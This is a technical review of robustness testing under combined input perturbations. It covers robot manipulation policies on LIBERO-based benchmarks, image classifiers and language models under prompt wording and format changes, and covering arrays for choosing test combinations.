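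Failures have accumulated if every item that fails the combination also failed at least one single-perturbation test. An emergent failure is an interaction in the sense that the item passed each of those tests but fails the combination. This doesn't require a complicated mechanism inside the model. For example, suppose a robot gripper can pick up a bowl when its aim is off by up to 1.5 cm. If a shifted camera moves its aim 1 cm to the left and a motor fault moves it another 1 cm left, the gripper misses, although it would have succeeded with either error alone. If the camera instead moved the aim 2 cm left and the motors moved it 1 cm back, the gripper would succeed even though the camera error alone would have made it miss, which is a compensated success. Alavi's experiments with several shortcuts showed the same pattern in image classifiers.

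Paired results are the best way to find interactions, but overall rates are sometimes enough. If the success rate is 95% on each of six single-perturbation tests, at least 70% of the items pass all six. If the combined success rate is 60%, at least 10% of the items must be emergent failures, which pass every single test but fail the combined one. In general, if combined success is below 100% minus the sum of the single error rates, the shortfall is the minimum rate of emergent failure. Combined success above the lowest single success rate proves that there are compensated successes, which fail at least one single test but pass the combined one. Between these limits, accumulated failures alone could explain the overall rates. Both arguments require the single and combined tests to cover the same items with the same perturbations.

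### Six robot policies under six perturbations

Sawada and Kasahara's benchmark, LIBERO-CTRL, is built on LIBERO, a simulation in which a robot arm does 40 tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. The models are vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Several succeed on more than 95% of ordinary LIBERO runs.

The six perturbations change the camera's position, the lighting, the arm's starting pose, the image quality, how accurately the arm carries out commands, and the wording of the instruction. Each perturbation except wording, which has no natural scale, doubles in size from mild to medium and again from medium to high. If the camera only moved around the scene, it would turn about 7° at mild severity and 28° at high.

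Sawada and Kasahara fixed 400 configurations at each severity, ten per task. Each configuration is a task, a starting state and one setting of each perturbation. Every policy attempted each configuration seven times, once with each of the six perturbations alone and once with all six combined at the same settings, for a total of 8,400 perturbed runs per policy across all severities.

Shared vulnerability was positive at every severity for five of the six policies, so multiplying the survival rates for single perturbations underestimated how often the same configuration would survive all six separate tests. For OpenVLA-OFT at mild severity, shared vulnerability was 4.6 points.

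The table shows the changes from the single tests to the combined one. Some of the rates follow from the reported totals and differences.

| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Net change | Total that switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.50% | 13.75% | +0.25 | 27.25% |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.50% | 12.50% | −4.00 | 29.00% |
| VLA-JEPA, mild | 9.75% | 8.75% | −1.00 | 18.50% |
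| VLA-JEPA, medium | 22.75% | 11.75% | −11.00 | 34.50% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, medium | 20.25% | 13.25% | −7.00 | 33.50% |

OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity is the clearest case of cancellation. Of the 400 configurations, 54 were emergent failures and 55 were compensated successes, so the single tests predicted the wrong outcome for more than a quarter of them. These errors nearly cancelled, and the predicted and observed success rates differed by only a quarter of a percentage point (95% confidence interval −6.0 to +6.5). An evaluator who compared only the two rates might have missed the errors.

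The net change was distinguishable from zero in 10 of the 18 combinations of policy and severity. It was not always a loss; for SmolVLA at medium severity, success under combined perturbations was 5.5 points higher than the share passing each perturbation alone.

A small amount of switching does not always mean that combinations are harmless. The sixth policy, PredVLA, nearly always failed when the instruction was reworded, and its success rate under combined perturbations was at most 1.2%. Few of its configurations passed every single-perturbation test, and only those could become emergent failures. UniVLA succeeded on only 3.8% of configurations under the high-severity camera change, so at most 3.8% could be emergent failures there.

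The combined test always uses all six perturbations, so it cannot show whether it takes all six to cause a failure or only two. Sawada and Kasahara also do not describe a separate check that each configuration remains solvable with all six applied. This matters little at mild severity, because VLA-JEPA succeeded on 87% of the combined configurations, but it leaves more uncertainty at high severity.

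### How much of the switching is chance

$\pi_{0.5}$, SmolVLA and VLA-JEPA choose their movements partly at random, so they may pass a configuration on one run and fail it on the next. Sawada and Kasahara repeated all the perturbed runs for these three policies with a new random seed. The rate of emergent failures changed by at most 2.25 points and the rate of compensated successes by at most 2.75.

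These rates could be stable even if different configurations switched each time. A policy that failed 5% of its runs at random, regardless of conditions, would pass all six single tests on 73.5% of configurations. About 3.7% of configurations would be emergent failures and 25.2% would be compensated successes. Nearly 29% would therefore switch, as many as for UniVLA at mild severity, even though no perturbation had any effect. A second set of runs would give almost the same rates, mostly from different configurations.

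Chance of this kind produces many more compensated successes than emergent failures, because a configuration can fail any of six single tests but only one combined test. Four of the five rows in the table show more emergent failures than compensated successes, which chance alone cannot explain. The combined condition must be harder than the single ones in those four cases.

The VLA-JEPA result at mild severity is harder to interpret. The model failed 52 combined configurations, and 39 of those (75%) were emergent failures. That share alone doesn't show that single tests predict combined failures poorly, because 88% of all configurations had passed every single test. If the combined failures had occurred at random, about 88% of them would have been emergent. The single tests did carry some information, since configurations that had passed all six failed the combination 11% of the time, compared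 with 27% for those that had failed at least one.

At least two explanations fit the numbers. In one, each perturbation adds its own small risk of failure to any run that includes it, for a total risk of 12% when all six are present. Since the single and combined runs are separate draws, about 10.6% of configurations would be emergent failures and another 10.6% compensated successes, close to the observed 9.75% and 8.75%. Combining the perturbations would then create no risk that was absent from the single tests.

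The other explanation starts from the 2.4% of runs that VLA-JEPA fails without any perturbation. If those failures are random, 13.6% of configurations would fail at least once in six unperturbed runs, slightly more than the 12% that failed a single test. The perturbations would then be harmless one at a time, and most of the 13% failure rate in the combined condition would be new. Telling these explanations apart would require running each configuration several times under each condition to estimate its chance of success. Sawada and Kasahara also repeated the analysis using only configurations that had succeeded without perturbation, and the rates barely changed in almost every case. This rules out starting states that the policy could never handle, but one success does not show how often a policy that fails at random would succeed again.

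The net change was less stable than its two components. At medium severity, it shrank from −7 points to −3 for $\pi_{0.5}$ on the second set of runs, while the −11 points for VLA-JEPA remained distinguishable from zero. If the perturbations contributed only independent risks, the expected net change would be zero or positive, so the VLA-JEPA result is the study's best evidence that a combination did more harm than independent risks would explain.

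Sawada and Kasahara do not list OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA among the random policies, so random choices of movement probably do not explain why their outcomes switch. But a grasp that barely works could fail after almost any small change. Testing two equally mild camera shifts on the same configuration would show how often outcomes switch without a combination, and how much of the 27.25% comes from combining perturbations.

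### Pairs of perturbations in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA-OFT under six perturbations separately and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials for each. The perturbations were object layout, background texture, lighting, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose and image noise. The paper left out reworded instructions because the model's apparent robustness to them was misleading. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one, and its success rate fell almost to zero when the instruction named a different object.

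They measured interaction with a covariance. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither perturbation, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one, $s_{11}$ the rate with both, and $T$ the sum of the four. If each condition has the same number of trials, $s_{11}/T$ is the share of all successes that occurred with both perturbations present. Fei and colleagues compare this with the share that would be expected if the two perturbations appeared among the successes independently:

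$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}}{T}-\frac{s_{10}+s_{11}}{T}\cdot\frac{s_{01}+s_{11}}{T}=\frac{s_{00}s_{11}-s_{10}s_{01}}{T^2}.$$

The second form shows that $\Delta$ is negative when $s_{11}$ is less than $s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$, the combined success rate predicted by multiplying the proportional effects of the two perturbations. The clean success rate was 97.1%, and it fell to 85.75% with a new background alone and 57.30% with a moved camera alone, so the predicted rate for both together is 50.6%. The actual rate was 37.70%, which gives $\Delta\approx-0.016$.

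The covariance was negative for all 15 pairs, and the difference was significant at the 5% level for 12 of them in a chi-square test. Fei and colleagues conclude that the perturbations interact and that the model's internal representations are entangled. A negative covariance is not enough to establish an interaction, because it can also occur when the two perturbations cause failures on different tasks. The experiment did not examine the model's representations, so it does not test whether they are entangled.

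The lower limit on the share passing both perturbations alone is a stricter test. Here it is for six of the pairs:

| Pair | Each alone | Product of the two | Minimum passing both alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and noise | 85.75%, 71.50% | 61.3% | 57.25% | 51.05% |
| Background and camera | 85.75%, 57.30% | 49.1% | 43.05% | 37.70% |
| Background and lighting | 85.75%, 82.10% | 70.4% | 67.85% | 67.10% |
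| Layout and background | 71.75%, 85.75% | 61.5% | 57.50% | 57.00% |
| Layout and lighting | 71.75%, 82.10% | 58.9% | 53.85% | 57.20% |
| Camera and starting pose | 57.30%, 39.10% | 22.4% | 0% | 19.05% |

The success rate was 6.2 points below the minimum with background and noise together, and 5.35 points below it with background and camera. The standard error of these differences is about 1.7 points, so both are unlikely to be chance. If the single and paired trials used the same mix of tasks and perturbation strengths, accumulated failures alone cannot explain either result, and at least 5% to 6% of the trials must have been emergent failures.

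Two more pairs are below their minimum by less than a point, which is within sampling error. The other 11 are above theirs, so accumulated failures could explain them if the two perturbations caused failures on largely different tasks. This seems unlikely, because OpenVLA-OFT tended to fail on the same configurations under different perturbations in LIBERO-CTRL. If its failures also overlapped here, the share of tasks passed under each perturbation alone would exceed the product of the two success rates, and every pair would have more emergent failures than compensated successes. Fei and colleagues did not link the outcomes, so this overlap is only inferred from another benchmark.

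### LIBERO-Pro2.0 and the one-in-eight scores

The largest apparent losses come from *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026). Its benchmark has 42 perturbations, of which 22 are set before a run begins and 20 occur during it, such as an object moving after the robot starts to reach for it. Five policies attempted the eight tasks reserved for evaluation under 20 combinations of two or three perturbations.

The benchmark scores a combination by subtracting the success rate under its most harmful single perturbation from the combined success rate. This gap is easy to compute, but it can be negative when failures simply add up. If two perturbations each cause failures on a different 10% of runs, the combined success rate is 80% and the gap is −10 points, even though the perturbations don't interact. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* states this limitation.

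Three combinations produced a much larger drop. All three include a change to the shapes and positions of an object and the container it has to fit into. The others add a change of colour or texture, a delay between the arm and the gripper, or that delay plus a new table surface. Applied alone, these perturbations left success rates of 69.6% to 99.2%. In the three combinations, every policy scored between 9.2% and 12.9%. The table shows the combination of fit and colour or texture:

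| Policy | Fit alone | Colour or texture alone | Minimum passing both alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 94.2% | 63.8% | 12.5% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 70.0% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Anchor-Align | 72.5% | 86.7% | 59.2% | 10.0% |
| FastWAM | 80.3% | 91.2% | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| Cosmos Policy | 87.5% | 99.2% | 86.7% | 12.9% |

Accumulated failures alone cannot produce these numbers. For Cosmos Policy, at least 74% of the runs would have to be emergent failures. But that calculation assumes the combined tasks contain the same perturbations as the single ones and are still possible for a robot, and there are several reasons to doubt these assumptions.

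Each of the eight tasks accounts for 12.5% of the score, and all 15 scores are close to that value, as if every policy almost always succeeded on one task and almost always failed the other seven. The five policies differ in design and in how well they handle the perturbations separately, so it would be surprising if they all failed to the same degree. Changing an object's colour also cannot make it too large for its container.

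The easier combinations show a similar pattern at the top of the scale. No policy exceeds 87.1% on any combination, just under seven tasks in eight, which would happen if one task could not be completed in any of the combined tests. Cosmos Policy, for instance, succeeds on about 96% of runs with degraded images and 93% with a reworded instruction, but on 85.4% with both.

Other results are hard to explain as properties of the policies. When an object blocks the place where the robot must put its load, success rates are between 15.3% and 21.4%. Adding a sudden displacement of the robot's joints raises them to between 60.0% and 80.8%. Perturbations during a run begin only when the robot reaches a certain phase of the task, so the displacement may sometimes prevent the obstacle from appearing. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeds on 65.3% of runs in which it drops an object and 94.2% of runs in which the instruction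 is restated, but on only 17.5% of runs with both. The other four policies succeed on between 18.3% and 38.2% of runs with a dropped object alone, and on between 0% and 2.9% when the instruction is also restated.

The benchmark's validation appears to cover only single perturbations. In six rounds of review, its makers watched $\pi_{0.5}$ attempt every perturbed task, corrected faulty tasks and removed those that could not be made valid. The evaluation set is described as having 335 perturbed tasks, one fewer than the 336 produced by applying 42 perturbations to each of eight tasks, so it does not appear to include the combinations. The appendices define each perturbation and list scores for the combinations, but describe no check that the combined tasks are solvable.

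Combining perturbations that are each valid can produce an invalid test, as when a photograph is both blurred and taken at dusk. A recording of a person completing each combined task by remote control would show that the task is possible. Until such recordings exist, the scores near 12.5% are weak evidence about the policies, even though they are the most dramatic figures in this area.

### Training on single perturbations

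Developers could try to prevent combined failures by training on the perturbations. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied layouts, backgrounds, lighting, cameras, instructions and noise. The success rate on their benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, but they did not repeat the pairwise tests with the new model.

The improvement did not carry over to a different set of perturbations. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the retrained version averaged 59.2% on perturbations set before a run, compared with 59.3% for the version it was meant to improve. On perturbations during a run, the figures were 63.8% and 64.3%.

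Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, tested whether training on single perturbations protects image classifiers against combinations. They used six corruptions: reduced contrast, blur, random noise, inverted colours, a 90° rotation and a swirl. They trained the classifiers on clean images and on images with one corruption, then tested them on 160 combinations of two to six corruptions. These include all 30 ordered pairs and a sample of the longer sequences. Order matters because blurring a noisy image gives a different result from adding noise to a blurred one.

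Mason and colleagues compared three ways of training on handwritten characters, small photographs of objects and photographs of faces:

- ERM trained one network on all the images together.
- Invariance training added a penalty that encouraged the network to represent an image in the same way whichever corruption it had.
- The modular method trained a network on clean images and then a separate module for each corruption. A module is a set of extra layers that converts the network's representation of a corrupted image into its representation of the clean one. At test, the researchers applied the module for each corruption present, one after another.

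ERM, invariance training and the modular method were all nearly as accurate on single corruptions as on clean images. On combinations, ERM and invariance training became less accurate with each added corruption, and with five or six they rarely did better than guessing. Invariance training was only slightly better than ERM. The modular method had the highest average accuracy in almost every comparison, apart from pairs of corruptions on faces, where invariance training was slightly more accurate.

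Some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable, because an image that has been blurred, swirled and covered in noise may no longer be recognizable. But inverting an image's colours and rotating it destroy no information, since both steps can be reversed exactly. Neither ERM nor invariance training matched its clean accuracy on any pair of corruptions, including the reversible pairs. Both came close to that accuracy on each corruption alone, so their accumulated failures on single corruptions could explain little of a substantial loss on a reversible pair. Unsolvable items also don't affect these losses, as they do the LIBERO-Pro2.0 scores.

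Mason and colleagues expected networks that represent the single corruptions more similarly to be more accurate on combinations. They measured this similarity in the last layer before classification and found no meaningful correlation with accuracy on combinations of corruptions applied to handwritten characters. Results on the other datasets were mostly the same, although networks trained with ERM showed a positive correlation on photographs of objects. A network can therefore represent blurred images and rotated images similarly without accurately classifying images that are both blurred and rotated.

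Mason and colleagues gave the modular method labels for the corruptions in each test image, which would seldom be available in practice. Part of its lead may come from those labels rather than from the separate modules. Its results also depended heavily on where in the network each module was placed. Positions that worked equally well for single corruptions gave very different results on combinations, and with another random seed the method did substantially worse on faces. Mason and colleagues ran three seeds and chose one for the main results because it was the most instructive. A different modular method, which repaired the image itself one corruption at a time, did relatively poorly on two or three corruptions but often beat all the others on larger combinations.

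The study appears to have no published direct replication. *A Modular System for Enhanced Robustness of Multimedia Understanding Networks* (2024) introduced a related test, ImageNetC-mixed, which applies one to three random corruptions to each ImageNet picture. The average result on that test includes both single corruptions and combinations, so it cannot by itself show how much harder the combinations are.

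Later evidence for modular networks comes from other kinds of combination. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) trained small networks to compute a mathematical function from examples covering only part of its range. A network with separate modules learned the function's components and was equally accurate on the missing part, while a fully connected network was much less accurate there. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models* (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models and tested them on unseen combinations of familiar concepts. Fully separating the concepts inside a network increased its parameter count by 600%. The paper's design, Attribute Invariant Networks, increased it by only 16% and improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines. Neither experiment combined image corruptions, so the results support the general idea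 that a network's structure affects how it handles new combinations but do not confirm Mason and colleagues' result.

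## Language models under combined changes of wording and format

A question to a language model can contain a misspelling, odd spacing and an irrelevant remark at once. Benchmarks have mostly applied such changes separately. *TESTNAV* (2026) cites ReCode as an example, which tests code-writing models under typing errors, changed capitals and extra spaces, one family of changes at a time.

### What can change in a prompt

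The main nuisance factors in a prompt are its wording, typing errors, layout, the order of the answer options and irrelevant text. An edit to any of them can change the task by accident:

| Factor | Usually harmless | Not harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Start" becomes "begin" | A synonym replaces a technical term |
| Typing errors | "Official" becomes "officail" | An error alters a number or a formula |
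| Layout | Extra blank lines | Extra spaces in code that depends on indentation |
| Order of options | The four options rotate | One option is "both A and B" |
| Irrelevant text | The user mentions a hobby | The remark bears on the answer |

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) checked the four types of edit most likely to remove information needed for the answer: typing errors, deleted short words, merged words and split words. An AI judge, which agreed with human annotators 94% of the time, found that only 5 of 2,400 edited questions had lost such information. Edits such as splitting "greater than" caused these losses.

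Changes to the answer options need a separate check that they leave the task unchanged. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) excluded 21 candidates from eight questions because their text depended on the order of the options. *LANTERN* (2026) replaces one option with a phrase such as "All of the Above". Exactly one option is still correct, but the model must rule out a different alternative, so a changed answer does not necessarily mean the model is sensitive to harmless edits.

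Paraphrasing can also make a question easier, and *perturber* (2026) calls it a confounded test for that reason.

### Best and worst prompts

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) introduced FormatSpread, which searches the prompt formats a user might choose and estimates a model's highest and lowest scores across them. The formats differ in details such as capitalization, spacing and separators.

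A year later, *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) reworded individual queries instead of changing one template for a whole test. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with the worst wordings and about 45 points higher with the best. If an evaluator picks the worst wording separately for each query, the score behaves like all-conditions accuracy.

Some of the early gaps came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. Gemma-2's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored it by the probabilities the model gave to the listed options. When another language model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were right, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

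Individual answers were less stable than the averages. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and only 73% of the questions were answered correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, 14% of the sampled questions switched between right and wrong even though overall accuracy barely moved. Hua and colleagues take the 73% as further evidence that templates matter little. That conclusion is fair for comparing average scores but less reassuring for someone who asks a question once.

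### How Brittlebench divides the variance

Romanou and colleagues applied 15 perturbations, one at a time, to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Six of them edit words or the spaces between them, three pad the question with extra characters at both ends, three add text such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and three paraphrase it. The table gives the drop, in percentage points, under the most harmful perturbation of each kind for five of the eight models:

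| Model | Accuracy, unchanged | Word edits | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The largest drop came from putting five quotation marks before and after the question, which halved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy. Scoring probably also explains part of this drop, because Romanou and colleagues accept an answer only if the model puts it inside a specified tag. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the same quotation marks reduced accuracy to 10.7%, well below the 20% to 25% expected from guessing among four or five options. The model probably often failed to give an answer that could be scored.

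To separate hard questions from sensitivity to the prompt, Romanou and colleagues record whether the model is right on each question under each perturbation. Let $p_i$ be the share of conditions in which it gets question $i$ right, and $\bar p$ the average of these shares. The variance of the right-or-wrong results then splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{item difficulty}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{changes within an item}}.$$

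The second part is zero if every question is always right or always wrong. Its share of the total is the brittleness score.

Suppose a model always gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, always gets 200 wrong, and gets the other 200 right under half of the conditions. Average accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The unstable questions contribute 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 of that, so the brittleness score is 0.05 / 0.21, or about 24%.

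For most of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, prompt changes account for roughly half of the variance. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the share is above 25%. This share, the brittleness score, can be high even when harmless edits change far fewer than half of the answers. A model that always gets 900 questions right and gets the other 100 right half the time scores 53%, though it has half as many unstable questions as the model in the example. Its score is high because it has no consistent failures, which keeps its total variance small.

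Prompt changes account for more than half of the variance across models on the MMLU and GPQA benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have become similarly competent on these tests, so they differ mainly in robustness. Guessing could also contribute, because a model that does not know an answer may guess differently when the prompt changes.

### Repeating the unchanged prompt

A language model usually picks each word at random according to its probability, so it may answer the same prompt differently each time. A setting called *temperature* controls this randomness, and at 0 the model should always pick the most probable word. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they describe the prompt's share of the variance as an upper limit. In the first example, the brittleness score would still be about 24% if the wording had no effect and the model's answers to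 the 200 unstable questions were effectively coin tosses.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measures this randomness by drawing new answers to the same question. Repeat runs also provide a baseline for judging the effect of perturbations. If the model chooses between two answers by a coin toss on 200 of the 1,000 questions, two runs of the unchanged prompt will disagree on about 100, or 10%. If 13% of answers then differ between the unchanged prompt and a misspelled one, an evaluator without the repeat run would attribute all 130 changes to the misspellings, but about 100 of them would have happened anyway.

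The comparison can also miss a real effect. Suppose the misspellings make the model get all 200 coin-toss questions wrong and affect nothing else. The model would otherwise get half of those questions right, so half of its answers to them change. The overall rate of changed answers is still 10%, but accuracy has fallen from 70% to 60%. Running both prompts several times and comparing the success rate on each question would reveal the effect. Both prompts need the same number of runs, since more runs give each answer more chances to change.

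Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran such a comparison at temperature 0. Three models had to call the right software functions for 150 requests. The prompt changes were mild, such as removing extra spaces or adding a generic instruction to use the tools. The percentages below, calculated from the correlations and standard deviations they report, are the share of requests on which one run succeeded and the other failed:

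| Model | Same prompt twice | Two different prompts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Changing the prompt mattered for two of the three models, but for Llama-3.3-70B it made no more difference than rerunning the same prompt. Chen and colleagues report much larger gaps for all three because they measure the spread across repeat runs using whole-test scores, but the spread across prompts using results on single requests.

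Testing whether a model responds to one particular detail requires a different baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. The gender result alone would have looked like evidence of bias. Repeat runs of the unchanged questions would show how much of the 14.1% came from the paraphrase.

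### Altered pictures with altered questions

The most detailed evidence on combinations comes from models that answer questions about photographs. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) started with 1,500 questions and made 20 versions of each photograph by changing blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast at four strengths. They made 20 versions of each question in the same way, with typing errors, spacing changes and similar edits. They then tested all 400 combinations of photograph and question versions.

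Wan and Wang looked for combined failures among the questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form and in all 40 single-change tests, so every failure they counted is an emergent failure. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when only the photograph was slightly blurred or only the question contained character errors, but answered "brown" when both changes were present.

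| Model | Questions passing every single test | Combined tests failed | Questions failing at least one combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 1.0% | 61.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 550 | 0.3% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 540 | 0.5% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 658 | 0.4% | 25.8% |

The last two columns differ so much because each question had 400 chances to fail. Each question had only 40 chances in the single tests, so the comparison does not show that a typical combination is especially dangerous. But the failures were concentrated in some questions. At a 0.5% failure rate, random failures would have affected about 87% of Qwen2.5-VL's questions. They affected 29%, and the model failed each of those questions under about seven combinations on average.

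Randomness explains few of these failures. Wan and Wang had each model always pick the most probable word, and when they repeated the failed tests for the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again. Among an equal number of matched tests that had passed, fewer than 1% failed on the second run. Grading mistakes explain somewhat more, since a manual review confirmed 57 of 71 failures.

Two annotators also checked a sample of 300 altered questions and found that all of them kept their meaning. They did not check the combinations, but the risk is lower than when two edits damage the same photograph, because a typing error in the question does not hide anything in the picture.

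In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) searched for harmful changes instead of testing a fixed set. In several set-ups, changing the image and text together did at least as much damage as changing only one, with smaller edits to each.

### Two changes to the same text

Brittlebench tests combined perturbations only in pairs, for one model on one benchmark. Romanou and colleagues applied two edits in sequence to MMLU questions and gave the edited questions to Qwen3-8B. Some pairs lowered accuracy by about 45 points, whereas the most harmful single edit lowered this model's accuracy by an average of 16.5 points across six benchmarks. The order of the edits mattered, and the second edit rarely restored the accuracy lost to the first. The researchers checked only single edits for changes in meaning, so some of the worst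 pairs may have made questions unreadable. They also report average accuracies rather than each question's results across the different edits.

A small experiment in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* does link the results. It crossed rewording with four orders of the answer options, using questions that the model answered correctly in every order before rewording. Of the 32 rewrites that failed in at least one order, 28 failed in exactly one, three in two, one in three and none in all four. At least 15 failed in the original order, and at most four of those also failed in another order. The model answered the other 11 or more correctly when the options were also reordered, so these were compensated successes. An evaluator who tested only one order would have found about nine of the 32 failures on average.

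Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested a combination that many users produce. They used software to rewrite questions in the style of beginners with eight different first languages, then added typing errors. The table shows the loss of accuracy on MMLU, in percentage points, at the highest rate of errors, averaged over the eight languages:

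| Model | Beginner's English | Typing errors | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.6 | 19.1 | 39.7 | 27.0 |

For the first three models, the loss from both changes together is close to the sum of the losses from each change alone. Liu and colleagues report a much larger departure from the sum for GPT-5.2, but this does not match their own accuracy figures. Llama-3-8B loses much less than the sum, perhaps because both changes make it fail on the same questions. The results are less regular on open-ended tasks. In a conversation test, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 lose more than the sum, while Qwen2.5-7B loses less.

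Rewriting a question in beginner's English may not always be a valid perturbation, because it can lose a technical term that the question depends on. Liu and colleagues report no check that the rewritten questions still had the same answers. They also ran the models at temperature 1.0 and report only total scores, so their results cannot separate emergent failures from compensated successes or from chance.

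Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) varied several features of the prompt together, including the instructions, the separators and the labels on the answer options. Their dataset, *DOVE*, is larger, with more than 250 million prompt variations and model outputs. They found that including worked examples in the prompt reduced sensitivity to these changes.

### Newer models

GPT-5.2 is the newest model tested on combined changes in these experiments, and the linked results on photographs come from models with at most about 8 billion parameters. By July 2026, researchers were using GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. High accuracy on ordinary prompts is weak evidence about how these newer models handle combined changes, since GPT-5.2 scored 85.7% on the original MMLU questions and 66.0% when both wording and format changed.

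Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning gave Claude Opus 4.5, the one commercial model on which they tested it, limited protection against typing errors, deleted short words or extra spaces in questions. These edits lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it. Reasoning helped accuracy more than robustness, and the edits also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as judged by GPT-5.

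Repeat runs are becoming harder to avoid. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 does not accept any temperature setting, so an evaluator cannot set it to 0 to reduce variation between runs. To test that model on two perturbations, an evaluator would need to run four prompts several times for each question: the original, each change alone, and both changes together.

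## Finding and estimating the worst combination

Four perturbations, each with five strengths and an off position, give $6^4$ = 1,296 settings. One of these leaves the input unchanged, 20 apply a single perturbation, 150 apply two, 500 apply three and 625 apply all four. Running every setting on 10,000 images takes about 13 million predictions, and ten perturbations would give more than 60 million settings. An evaluator therefore has to choose which settings to run and decide whether the worst result comes from a weakness in the model, an unsolvable test or chance.

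### Covering arrays

Software testers faced the same problem long before machine learning researchers did. They usually use a *covering array*, a list of tests in which every combination of values of any $t$ factors appears at least once. The number $t$ is the array's strength, so an array of strength 2 covers every pair.

In an example from NIST, the US standards agency, four factors with two values each have 16 combinations, but five tests cover every pair of values: 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. For any two factors, these tests include 00, 01, 10 and 11.

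With four perturbations at six levels each, any two perturbations have 36 pairs of levels, so a covering array needs at least 36 tests. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 37 as the smallest possible size. Those 37 tests cover all 216 pairs of levels across the six pairs of perturbations, with less than 3% of the possible settings.

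Covering every triple takes 216 tests, a sixth of the settings. One can build the list by numbering the levels 0 to 5, writing down every combination of the first three perturbations, and setting the fourth to the remainder when their sum is divided by six. Any three levels then determine the remaining one, so each triple appears exactly once. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, notes that mathematicians know the smallest size of such a list systematically only for special cases, such as pairs of two-valued factors.

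With $n$ factors at $v$ levels, the number of tests grows roughly as $v^t\log n$, so adding factors increases it much less than adding levels to each factor.

The case for stopping at pairs or triples comes from experience with ordinary software. NIST reports that one or two factors cause most failures, and that it has never seen a failure that needed more than six. *TestifAI* (2026), which applies the idea to perturbed inputs, describes this as an assumption. The assumption is less safe for neural networks. A program may fail because of a single line that checks two factors, such as whether the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2. A network adds up many weak influences, as in Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts, so its failures need not come from just a few of them.

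### Failures that an array can miss

Testing every pair of factors can miss a failure that requires three, such as that of the duck classifier that fails only on lawns, at dusk and out of focus. Four tests cover every pair of settings for these factors: no factor present, lawn with dusk, lawn with blur, and dusk with blur. The classifier has its normal 2% error rate on all four. Another array of four tests, with each factor alone and all three together, also covers every pair and would expose the failure. Which array the evaluator's software produces is a matter of chance.

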